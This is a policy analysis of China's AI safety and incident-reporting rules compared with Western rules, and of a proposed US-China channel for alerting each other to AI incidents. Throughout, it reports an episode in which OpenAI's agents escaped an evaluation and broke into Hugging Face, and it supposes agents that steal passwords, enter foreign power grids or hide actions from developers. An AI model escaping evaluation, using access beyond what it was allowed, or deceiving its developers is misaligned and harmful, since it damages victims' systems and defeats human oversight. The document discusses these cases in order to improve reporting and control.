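The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 is the fullest official Chinese statement on frontier risks. It adds preventing loss of control to its principles. China Daily quoted a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory who called this change a "major leap" in the logic of governance. The framework also warns that people could misuse open-source models, a sensitive subject in China because its leading developers publish many of their model weights.

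SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists five levels of risk, from "low" to "extremely serious". The level depends on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. TC260 is preparing a national standard on how to assign these levels.

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the framework as a technical document from the standards committee, so a developer that ignored it would not break any law. But the Carnegie Endowment sees it as a possible foundation for future policy, partly because so many influential institutions worked on it.

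#### Red lines and company promises

The framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, is closest to what Western developers publish. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. A model that approaches a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and more oversight before work continues. If it crosses a red line, the developer may have to restrict further development or release. One red line for biology covers models that make it easier to obtain and spread harmful agents, and the framework lists tests of biological knowledge that developers can use to check for this.

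Zhang and colleagues report that 17 Chinese AI companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, promised in December 2024 to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. Five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025. But a survey by Concordia AI found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI promised at the 2024 Seoul AI summit to publish safety frameworks, but none had done so by December 2025. Companies outside China also broke this promise, and eight of the 20 signatories in total had published no framework. Companies that publish no results may still be testing, as DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyber offence but kept the results private.

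#### Testing and traceability in 2026

China amended its Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, according to *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026), a guide from Japan's trade agency, JETRO. The amendment took effect at the start of 2026. In May, CNCERT announced a programme of AI cybersecurity testing under the guidance of several government agencies. Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative on AI cybersecurity* (2026) classes the programme as a testing requirement still under deliberation.

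China's labelling rules require providers to embed information about the origin of AI-generated content in the file. This helps investigators trace a fake video to its source, but tracing what an agent did inside a computer network requires logs of its actions. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), on AI safety practice in industry, acknowledges more broadly that AI systems are harder to test than conventional ones and that traditional management methods fit them poorly.

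When OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026, the authorities responded within a few weeks and without a new law. The industry ministry's vulnerability database warned in February that misleading instructions, poor settings or a malicious takeover could lead the agent to act without authorisation. In March CNCERT warned that the agent could misread an instruction and delete emails or important production data. Central regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies, and an industry alliance advised organisations to monitor agents in real time and be ready to shut them down and trace what had happened. These measures targeted organisations that used the agent and would have done little about a dangerous model still in training.

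### What a company must do after an incident

Article 14 of the 2023 measures requires a provider that discovers illegal content to promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem (for example by retraining the model), and report to the relevant authority. If the provider discovers that a user is breaking the law with its service, it must warn the user or restrict or end their access, keep records, and report the violation. The article sets no deadline in hours and no minimum severity, so even one illegal answer could require a report.

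This duty fits a chatbot that produces banned text much better than an agent that escapes from a test. The measures also exempt companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. OpenAI's agents were running on research models when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and a Chinese developer whose unreleased models did the same would probably have had no duty to report the break-in under these measures.

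#### Severity grades and deadlines

The national rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025, impose a broader duty. They apply to anyone who runs a network or provides services through one in China, so they cover AI companies without mentioning AI. To count as an incident, an event must harm a network, an information system or its data, and have a negative effect on the country, society or the economy. Latham & Watkins' *China’s CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* gives the thresholds for the top three of four grades, and an incident needs to meet only one of a grade's thresholds to qualify for it.

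| Effect | Relatively major | Major | Particularly major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens whose personal data leaks | Over 1 million | Over 10 million | Over 100 million |
| Direct economic loss | Over RMB 5 million | Over RMB 20 million | Over RMB 100 million |
| Outage of critical information infrastructure | Over 10 minutes in full, or 30 minutes for main functions | Over 1 hour in full, or 3 hours for main functions | Over 6 hours in full, or 24 hours for main functions |
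| Disruption of essential services such as water and electricity | Over 100,000 people, or 30% of a city | Over 1 million people, or 50% of a city | Over 10 million people, or 50% of a province |

Anything less serious is a "general" incident, and lawyers disagree about whether companies must report those. Latham & Watkins thinks they must, whereas Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) says the duty starts at "relatively major" incidents. The second reading fits the text better, because section 4 of China Law Library's English version, *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, requires operators to grade an incident when they become aware of it and to report it if it falls in the top three grades.

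The deadlines depend on who runs the network. A Cyberspace Administration official set them out in an interview that the news site Huanqiu republished, Huanqiu's *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问* (2025):

- If the incident affects critical information infrastructure, the operator has one hour to tell the police and the department that protects the infrastructure. If the incident is major or worse, that department has another 30 minutes to inform the national authorities.
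- Central government bodies have two hours to tell their own cyberspace office, which has one more hour to pass on a major incident.
- Everyone else, probably including most AI developers, has four hours to tell the provincial cyberspace office. That office also has one hour to pass on a major incident.

An operator cannot investigate an attack properly in four hours, so its first report may cover only the affected systems, the time and place, the known effects and its response. It must add the rest within 24 hours and send a full analysis of causes, damage, responsibility and lessons within 30 days of resolving the incident. If late, false or missing reports lead to serious harm, the operator and the people responsible face heavier penalties. An operator that took sensible precautions and reported on time may receive a lighter penalty or none.

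Suppose a Chinese developer's agent broke into a Chinese model-sharing site and caused a loss of RMB 6 million (over $800,000). The site would have four hours to report. The developer's duty is less certain, because the text does not clearly address harm that one operator's software causes on another's network. Requiring the victim to report can still be useful. Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems days before OpenAI realised its agents were responsible, so a report from the victim would have reached an authority first, although it would not have identified the attacker.

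#### The TC260 guide

TC260's September 2025 emergency response guide applies more directly to AI. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) lists ten categories of incident, including content breaches, data leaks and cyberattacks. The guide grades incidents by factors such as the importance of the affected service and the size of the business loss. According to LexisNexis' *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025), the categories follow an existing national standard for cybersecurity incidents. This probably makes the guide easier for security teams to adopt.

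Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* (2025) describes what a provider should do in each of four phases:

1. To prepare, it writes plans for each category and level of incident, sets up a response team and runs drills.
2. To monitor, it analyses data and sets up automatic alerts.
3. To respond, it assesses the incident, starts the right plan, investigates, restores the service and tests it. It reports incidents of level 3 and above immediately, and lesser ones through a routine procedure.
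4. To improve, it reviews its performance and repeats its exercises.

The preparation phase also includes keyword libraries, which help catch banned text but would do little to detect an agent stealing passwords. TC260 describes its practice guides as technical documents that publicise standards and offer guidance, so a provider can depart from this guide unless another rule requires the same step.

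#### AI in the national emergency plan

The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, among the subjects that need "mass monitoring and prevention". Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. That seems plausible, especially as President Xi called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI two months later. But the same list includes network data security, where most incidents are far from catastrophic, and the listing does not specify which models a developer should test or when to stop.

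### The emergency-management cycle

China's Emergency Response Law sets out four phases for handling floods, industrial accidents and epidemics, and Zhang and colleagues apply those phases to AI. They define an AI catastrophe as one that could be expected to cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage.

| Phase in the law | What Zhang and colleagues would have developers do |
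|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Set capability thresholds, choose safeguards for each, and agree on how to contact the authorities |
| Monitoring and early warning | Test models regularly, and watch for suspicious requests and signs of models copying themselves |
| Response and rescue | Restrict or suspend the dangerous model, fix the fault and report the incident |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigate without seeking someone to blame, change the safeguards and rehearse past incidents |

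The paper's main idea is that a frontier safety framework covers the first two phases, preparedness and monitoring. A framework is a set of "if-then" commitments, in which the developer commits to taking precaution Y if a model can do X. The developer prepares by deciding on precautions before it needs them, and monitors by testing whether the model has reached the point where they are needed.

In the earlier example, where a model attacks 20 simulated company networks, the developer might decide in the first phase to restrict any model that breaks into 10 or more to vetted security firms. In the second phase, the developer tests each new version, and if one breaks into 12, the restriction applies immediately.

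The paper compares these tests to China's earthquake sensors. The comparison is helpful but makes the tests sound a little more reliable than they are, because a sensor detects an earthquake that has already begun, while a capability test estimates what a model might do later, in conditions the testers may not have imagined. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their approach works less well for unforeseen dangers and depends on good tests, sensible thresholds and companies keeping their commitments.

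One proposal is to enforce frontier safety requirements through China's existing model registry. The authorities would register a model only if its developer had a frontier safety framework and the model had passed tests for catastrophic risks, in addition to the existing tests for 31 other risks. The framework would have to set several thresholds above the model's current abilities. This is practical because companies already submit documents and test results for registration, and regulators could adopt Shanghai AI Laboratory's set of frontier tests.

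The weakness is that registration comes shortly before public release. OpenAI's agents escaped during an evaluation, at a stage when a Chinese company would not yet have had to register anything. A company could also promise in its framework to run tests during training, but regulators would need a way to check this before a model launches, and also for models that never do.

### How the duties compare with American and European ones

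The table covers duties to report incidents. The EU Code row applies to companies that have signed the Code.

| Rule | Risks covered | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, generative AI measures | Illegal content and illegal use | The provider discovers either one | Promptly | The relevant authority | No rule in Article 14 |
| China, cybersecurity incident rules | Harm to networks, systems and data that also affects the public | An incident graded relatively major or worse | 1, 2 or 4 hours | Usually the provincial cyberspace office; for critical infrastructure, the police and the responsible department | None required |
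| EU Code | Serious harm linked to a general-purpose model, and serious cybersecurity breaches | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2 to 15 days | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Reports are confidential |
| California and New York | Stolen or altered weights, catastrophic harm, loss of control, deception of the developer | One of four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York; 24 hours for imminent danger | A state office | Anonymised yearly summaries |

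#### Where the duties really overlap

Chinese and EU requirements are most alike in their reporting procedures. Both count the deadline from when the company becomes aware of a problem, accept an incomplete first report and require an analysis of causes later. Both also try to make reporting less risky for the company. China may reduce penalties for a company that reports on time, and the Code does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. An engineer could probably use much the same internal form for both, but would have to complete it far sooner in China.

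Framework 2.0, the EU Code and the American state laws also overlap in the catastrophic risks they cover, which include help with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Framework 2.0 is only guidance, so it encourages Chinese developers to consider these risks, whereas California law requires developers to publish how they handle them.

#### Where only the words match

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so English translators have to choose between them. The official English title of GB/T 45654 uses "security requirements", while CSET's translation uses "safety requirements". The standard covers much more than the hacking an English reader might associate with "security" or the accidents they might associate with "safety".

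China's safety requirements also cover political content. CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, a translation of a draft standard, explains that the standard's concept of safety and security includes physical safety and preventing disinformation, but also censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. The Cyberspace Administration of China's 2023 measures require services to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred or incites people to overthrow the socialist system. A Chinese provider could fail its "safety assessment" because its model criticised the party. It could also pass without anyone testing whether the model could attack a power grid.

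"Risk level" also means different things in China's Framework 2.0 and the EU Code. The Framework considers a system's setting and number of users as well as its intelligence, while the Code bases its tiers on capabilities. A chatbot of ordinary ability with 300 million users might therefore rank high in China and low under the Code. A powerful research model used by ten engineers could well rank low in China and high under the Code.

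#### What each side lacks

The binding Chinese rules described here do not require developers to publish a frontier safety framework or to report a model that deceives its engineers. If a model copied a password and hid this from its developer, California might require a report, but China's incident rules would apply only if the model also caused enough damage to a network or its data.

The Western AI rules have no deadline comparable to China's four-hour one, and they place the duty to report on the developer rather than the victim. They also do not cover political speech. In the United States, a duty to report such content would be very hard to defend in court because the Constitution protects speech.

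China may impose the broader duty to report dangers before they cause harm. According to Latham & Watkins, separate regulations on network data, in force since January 2025, require a company to report within 24 hours if it finds a defect or other risk in its products that threatens national security or the public interest. The authorities could perhaps apply this rule to an AI agent that keeps trying to escape, although the regulations were evidently written for ordinary software flaws.

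The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a mainly Chinese group, examined public information on 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, setting thresholds in advance, and keeping the ability to roll back or shut down a model.

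## Whether shared baselines could support trust between the United States and China

Incident procedures are one of the few parts of AI safety where Chinese and Western requirements already look alike. In 2024, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* suggested that the United States and China could agree on standards for incident response and recovery, and that this might help them trust each other. Two years later the two governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents, but they have agreed on very little about how it would work.

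### The 2024 proposal

AI safety institutes are state bodies whose technical staff study and test advanced models. The 2024 brief examined how they could help write international standards. It compared three groups of countries on responsiveness (how quickly the group could write and revise a standard), legitimacy (how widely countries and other interested parties would accept the standard) and expertise (whether the group's members know enough to write a usable one).

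| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | What it could best write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI: ten countries, including the US, and the EU | High | Low | High | Standards that reflect shared values, such as safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The US and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Standards that build trust and set a safety baseline, such as incident response and recovery plans |
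| Members of SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee for AI | Low | High | Low | Standards that need broad participation, such as those on how systems exchange data |

These ratings are judgements, and the brief gives reasons on both sides for some. Two rivals could move faster than the dozens of countries in SC 42, but China might not want to join a forum full of American allies, so the American institute could deal with a Chinese counterpart alone. The brief names CAICT, the government-affiliated institute that tests Chinese models, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence as candidates. A two-country deal would leave out industry, civil society and poorer countries, although a standard backed by both AI powers would probably spread anyway.

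The groups could work in parallel. For example, the allies could decide how many test networks a model may break into before its developer must restrict it, while the United States and China agree only on what a developer does after an agent escapes. This division makes sense because two governments can agree on who should contact whom even if they disagree about how much danger is acceptable.

The brief covers trust in only a sentence or two. It says that shared incident plans "might" help but does not explain how. This claim depends on several assumptions, some much more likely to hold than others.

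The safest conclusion is that the subject is ready for a standard, as NIST thought in 2024. Countries with very different politics can also agree on such a text. China adopted the first part of ISO/IEC 27035, on managing security incidents, as a national standard in 2017, so security teams in both countries can work from the same document. The two governments still regularly accuse each other of hacking, so a shared procedure has not produced much trust on its own.

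The brief also assumed that safety institutes would negotiate. Instead, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads for the United States and has met Vice Premier He Lifeng to set up the dialogue, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. A May 2026 analysis from Fudan University described the trade teams as a practical choice because they already had frequent and stable contact, and predicted that the AI talks would lean towards trade matters such as export controls as a result. With trade officials negotiating, the high rating for expertise may not hold unless they bring engineers.

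Companies would also need to follow the standard. Chinese regulators could include it in what they expect of developers before registering a model. The US government would depend on developers' cooperation, because no AI-specific federal law requires them to report incidents to it.

The case for shared baselines is weakest in assuming that a country becomes more trustworthy once its developers have incident plans. OpenAI had responders, monitors and procedures in July 2026, and its agents still broke into Hugging Face. A Chinese official who read those procedures in June would have learned what OpenAI intended to do, but they were a poor guide to what it did.

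### Four ways a baseline might build trust

In an AI incident, governments can trust each other without goodwill if each can roughly predict what the other will do and has some reason to believe its messages. A shared baseline could help in four ways.

**Shared definitions** would keep the two sides from misreading each other. If a Chinese duty officer reports a "major AI security incident", the American counterpart needs to know whether a chatbot has produced banned political content or an AI agent has gained access to a power grid. The two governments would need to agree, in both languages, on a short list of events, with examples of what does and does not qualify. This is the least demanding of the four because neither side has to reveal a secret, but it is still easy to get wrong. The White House said in September that both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence",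 while Chinese statements kept calling it AI. That mismatch is harmless, but a similar disagreement over the word "incident" could do harm.

**Timely warnings** could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. For a warning to arrive in time, the developer has to notice the incident and tell its government, which then has to reach someone in the other government with the authority to hold back a response. A fast hotline shortens only the last step. In the Hugging Face case, most of the delay came earlier, before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved.

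**Evidence of precautions** would show each government that the other's developers take care. This is the most ambitious of the four because someone has to verify the evidence, and audits that could catch a determined cheat were not feasible at the start of 2026. As a smaller step, each side could send the other a short account of a past incident and the safeguard that failed, or let visitors watch engineers practice shutting down a harmless model. In November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing models before release. Such an exchange can help a careful laboratory improve, but it does not show whether any laboratory follows the practices.

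Regular contact would help officials judge an unusual message. In *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, argue that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". Officials who speak every month learn who can make decisions and how long an answer normally takes. The talks need stable staff, a fixed schedule and enough minor business to fill the meetings. They also need protection from unrelated disputes, which is harder to arrange. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled several series of military talks, including one on safety at sea that did not resume until 2024.

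### When an agent crosses the border

The channel would matter most if an AI agent from one country's laboratory entered the other's infrastructure. The researcher Christopher LaRoche raised this case in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 15 November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that he thought it unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

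Suppose an American laboratory is testing an agent's hacking skills, and the agent escapes and enters the control network of a Chinese electricity company. Eight hours later, the company's staff find the intrusion. They see traffic from American servers, stolen passwords and a new method of attack, all consistent with a state intelligence operation. China's rules give the company an hour to alert the authorities. Officials in Beijing could be discussing retaliation that same day, before anyone in Washington or at the laboratory knows about the intrusion.

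A channel meant only for warnings would go unused at that point, so the two governments should also be able to use it to ask questions. Beijing could send the time of the intrusion and the server addresses, and ask whether an American developer was running a test. Washington could then call the few companies that might be responsible and have each check its records. Hugging Face's records contained OpenAI's server name, so such a question might have identified the source days earlier.

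#### How much a warning should reassure

Suppose instead that Washington warns Beijing that the intrusion is an accident. Beijing has to decide how much to believe it. All the numbers below are invented.

Before the warning, Chinese officials put the probability of an accident at 30% and of an attack at 70%. They expect Washington to send a warning after 80% of accidents and, as a trick, after 20% of attacks. Bayes' rule then gives:

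P(accident, given a warning) = (0.30 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.24 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 63%

The probability of an accident has doubled because a warning is four times as likely after an accident as after an attack. But an attacker who understands this has a good reason to send a false warning. If attackers sent warnings 70% of the time, the probability of an accident given a warning would be 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.49), or about 33%. The officials would then learn almost nothing from a warning, because it would be almost as likely after an attack as after an accident.

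The existence of a channel also changes what silence means.

| How often a warning would arrive | Probability of an accident after a warning | Probability of an accident after silence |
|---|---|---|
| After 80% of accidents and 20% of attacks | 63% | 10% |
| After 80% of accidents and 70% of attacks | 33% | 22% |
| On the first day, after 10% of accidents and 5% of attacks | 46% | 29% |

In the first row, officials expect to be warned of 80% of accidents, so they take silence as strong evidence of an attack and lower the probability of an accident from 30% to 10%. On the first day, however, the laboratory may simply not have noticed the escape. If only a tenth of accidents produce a warning that soon, as in the last row, silence should hardly change their estimate. Each government should therefore tell the other how long its developers usually take to detect an escape, because the channel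 could otherwise lead officials to mistake an accident for an attack.

A warning is more convincing if it includes evidence that the recipient can check, or that an attacker would be reluctant to give. Washington might list every account the agent had taken over and announce the minute at which the laboratory would cut it off. Chinese engineers could then compare the list with their own logs and watch the traffic stop. An attacker could also disclose the accounts and cut off the agent, but it would lose its access to the network.

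In the pessimistic case, the warning alone left the probability of an accident at 33%. Suppose Washington could supply such evidence with 60% of honest warnings, and would supply it with only 10% of false ones. Evidence that checks out would then raise the probability to (0.24 × 0.60) ÷ (0.24 × 0.60 + 0.49 × 0.10) = 0.144 ÷ 0.193, or about 75%. The evidence would be weaker if the attacker had already copied everything it wanted, because it would then lose little by giving up access.

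Shared incident plans have a more specific role in supporting trust than the 2024 brief gave them. A plan can require developers to log what each agent did, record the minute they stopped it, and know which employee may release those records to the government. The plan itself gives the Chinese government little reason to be reassured, but a developer that follows it can produce checkable evidence within hours. If a developer has wiped its servers, it may never be able to prove its account.

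### What the two governments have agreed

The channel came out of a series of presidential meetings in 2026. During President Trump's visit to China in May, he and President Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September, Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The talks did not cover chip export controls, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

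Beijing accepted the idea within a week. At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (SI is its abbreviation for super intelligence) and a dialogue on risks and benefits. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported the same two points from the Chinese side. The governments also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

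The announcement left out most of the practical details. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what the two sides would tell each other. On 3 October the United States was still preparing to propose an emergency notification system, according to the headline of Brown's *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026). The two countries had apparently agreed in September to have a channel and to design it later.

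Bessent described the plan more fully in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Bessent wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and expected an exchange of practices for testing models and keeping human judgement in command.

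Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI safety risks, and for AI to remain under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). A day later, the White House had not released its own account, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

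Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". This was a change from his earlier argument that regulation would help China win the AI race. He did not specify the guardrails' content, timetable or method, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

Bessent said the same day that the presidents had agreed that AI should never take major military action without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The understanding could matter a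 great deal for weapons, but it would not help with an agent that escapes from a civilian laboratory, because no commander would have decided to deploy it.

The table shows where the incident channel stood in late November 2026.

| Question | What the governments have made public | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Bessent spoke of "serious incidents" | Whether an escaped agent, a stolen model or a near miss would count |
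| Staffing | Bessent and He Lifeng have met to create the dialogue | Who answers at night, and whether that person understands the technology |
| Reply time | Nothing | How soon the recipient must acknowledge a message and answer a question |
| Content | The two sides would alert each other | What facts and evidence an alert must include |
| Obligation | The two sides will establish a channel | Whether either of them has to use it |

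Neither government appears to have announced that the channel is operating. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Proposals for the channel

Outside experts have mostly proposed questions for the negotiators to settle. Stephen Wu, founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, told AFP that the channel's value depends on whether the text defines an incident and who staffs each end. He gave a stolen model, an intrusion that uses AI, and a market crash as possible incidents. Each would need different people to respond. A finance ministry is well placed to discuss a market crash, but it would need a security engineer to discuss an intrusion usefully.

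Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* is also concerned with who takes part. When the two governments discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. A similar mismatch on an incident channel could waste hours. If an American engineer asked for the agent's network logs, a Chinese diplomat might reasonably treat this as an intelligence request and refer it to superiors.

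The Brookings analysis lists open-source models as another matter to settle. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, so a criminal in a third country could use one to build an agent that attacks an American hospital. Beijing could truthfully say that the model was Chinese and that it did not know who was running it. An alert form should therefore have separate fields for the model's developer and the agent's operator, because a single "country of origin" box would confuse the two.

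| Proposal | What it would have the two sides do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bessent's plan | Alert each other to serious incidents, and exchange testing practices | Threshold, form of the message and duty to reply |
| LaRoche | Use a hotline when agents cross into the other country's systems | How to prove that an intrusion was an accident |
| Wu | Define an "incident" and name the people at each end | Which definition to choose |
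| Brookings | Settle who takes part, and how to treat open models and chip controls | How the line would work during an incident |
| Kelly and colleagues | Talk regularly before a crisis | How to keep talks going during a dispute |
| The 2024 brief | Have safety institutes negotiate shared response and recovery plans | How governments would warn each other |

These proposals are mostly compatible. The main choice is between a broad channel and a narrow one. A broad channel would cover bioweapons, market crashes and disinformation as well as escaped agents, so officials would rarely have to wonder whether an event qualified. But it would need many more experts, and the two governments would probably disagree about political content. A narrow channel would be easier to staff and to test. An illustrative minimum might look like this:

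1. Either side sends a message when an agent run from its territory has probably entered the other's systems, or when the other's agent seems to have entered its own.
2. A duty officer is on call at each end day and night, and can wake an engineer.
3. The recipient acknowledges the message within one hour and gives a first answer within 12, even if the answer is "we do not know yet".
4. Each alert includes the time, the server addresses, the affected systems, whether the agent has stopped, and at least one fact that the recipient can check.
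5. The two sides rehearse an invented incident every few months.

Acknowledging an inquiry within one hour should be achievable, since China already expects operators of critical infrastructure to report incidents that quickly. Answering within 12 hours would be harder for the US government, which might have to call several companies that have no federal duty to reply. Those companies could agree in advance to answer such questions, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence would be a convenient place to add that commitment.

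### Two precedents: ships and reactors

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships and aircraft harassed each other at sea, and some collided. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972. It set rules for how crews behaved near each other, without limiting how many ships either navy could have or where on the high seas they could sail. Crews had to keep clear, use agreed signals and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Each country also had to give notice, normally three to five days ahead, of exercises that could endanger ships or aircraft. The navies exchanged information through their attachés after collisions and other incidents, and met every year to review complaints.

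Serious incidents became less common, although relations were improving at the time, so the decline cannot be attributed to the agreement alone. The yearly meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when much other contact broke down. But in February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea, where the United States claimed a right of passage. The agreement's rules applied to the high seas, so they did little to settle that dispute.

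Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September 1986, after the Soviet Union failed to warn other countries promptly about the Chernobyl accident. The reactor exploded on 26 April, but the Soviet Union announced an accident only on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Under the convention, a country must notify others "forthwith" of an accident that has released or may release radioactive material across a border, if the release could matter for safety there. It can notify them directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The convention lists what to report, including the time, place, likely cause, weather and protective measures. The United States and China are both parties.

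The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident has a mixed record. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that its facilities were the source, and no country reported an accident. The amounts over Europe were too small to endanger health, so a government could argue that it had no duty to notify anyone even if the material was its own. Governments will often have that excuse when the duty to report depends on serious harm abroad. The EU and American duties to report AI incidents have a similar weakness.

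| Feature | Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Early Notification, 1986 | AI channel, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Listed manoeuvres, and collisions or damage | A release that could matter for safety in another country | "Serious incidents", with no public definition |
| Contacts | The two navies, through attachés | National contact points and the IAEA, at all hours | Not public |
| Time limit | Three to five days before dangerous exercises; "timely" information after an incident | "Forthwith" | Not public |
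| Required content | Incident details and notices of exercises | A detailed list | Not public |
| Regular contact | Yearly review by the navies | Mainly through the IAEA | A dialogue that was due to meet in November |
| What the other side can check | Crews see each other's conduct | Monitoring stations detect fallout | Victims' logs may show where an agent came from |

Both precedents cover conduct that the other side can observe. Under the 1972 agreement, American crews could see whether a Soviet ship kept its distance, so the Soviet navy did not have to prove that it trained its captains well. A standard for a developer's internal procedures is more like a rule on training captains, because neither government can easily tell whether the other's companies follow it.

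An AI agreement could therefore begin with what each government can observe of the other's conduct, which includes whether it answers questions on time, whether an agent stops when its developer said it would, and whether the same laboratory's agents keep coming back. A good record over several years would give some indirect evidence about the internal procedures that nobody can inspect, but the evidence would be weak in the first year, when there may be only one or two incidents.

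Under the 1972 agreement, each navy made promises about ships it commanded. Governments cannot easily reproduce that advantage for AI, since Washington does not run OpenAI or Anthropic. The nuclear convention is a closer model in this respect because governments also answer for private power companies, which they normally license and can require to report accidents.

### Objections

Critics fairly object that neither country can verify what happens inside the other's laboratories. Beijing would learn little from an American certificate, and an American visitor to a Chinese developer would see only what the hosts chose to show. This greatly weakens the claim that a shared process standard would prove that the other side takes precautions. It weakens the case for the incident channel much less, because a government can check a specific warning against its own logs without inspecting any laboratory.

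#### Giving away weaknesses

A warning can also reveal secrets. If an American agent entered a Chinese network through an unknown flaw in common software, a full explanation would give Beijing a way into every other network that used the software. The Chinese company might not want Washington to know how long it took to notice the agent. The two sides can avoid some of this by leaving the method out of the first alert, since Beijing does not need it to judge whether the developer has stopped its agent. But the victim will eventually need to know which flaw to fix. The developer could report the flaw to the software's maker first and tell the victim once a patch is available, though the victim would remain exposed in the meantime.

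Officials may also fear that an admission will be used against them in a trade negotiation or in court. The EU Code deals with a similar fear by providing that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the two governments could copy that clause.

#### Export controls

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced American chips. Mint reports that the Treasury, whose secretary leads the talks with China, directed and wrote the rule with the National Security Council. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The American offer looks one-sided to some in China. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage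 (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)).

Cui's description seems accurate. Bessent has said that the American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. But rivals can share an interest in avoiding accidents. The United States and the Soviet Union kept their rules for ships while they competed in almost everything else. The practical danger is that one side suspends the channel to protest against a new restriction, as China suspended the military talks in 2022. Keeping chip controls out of the AI talks, as the negotiators did in September, reduces this risk. Moving the daily work from the trade teams to technical staff would reduce it further, because the technical staff could keep answering messages while ministers argued about chips.

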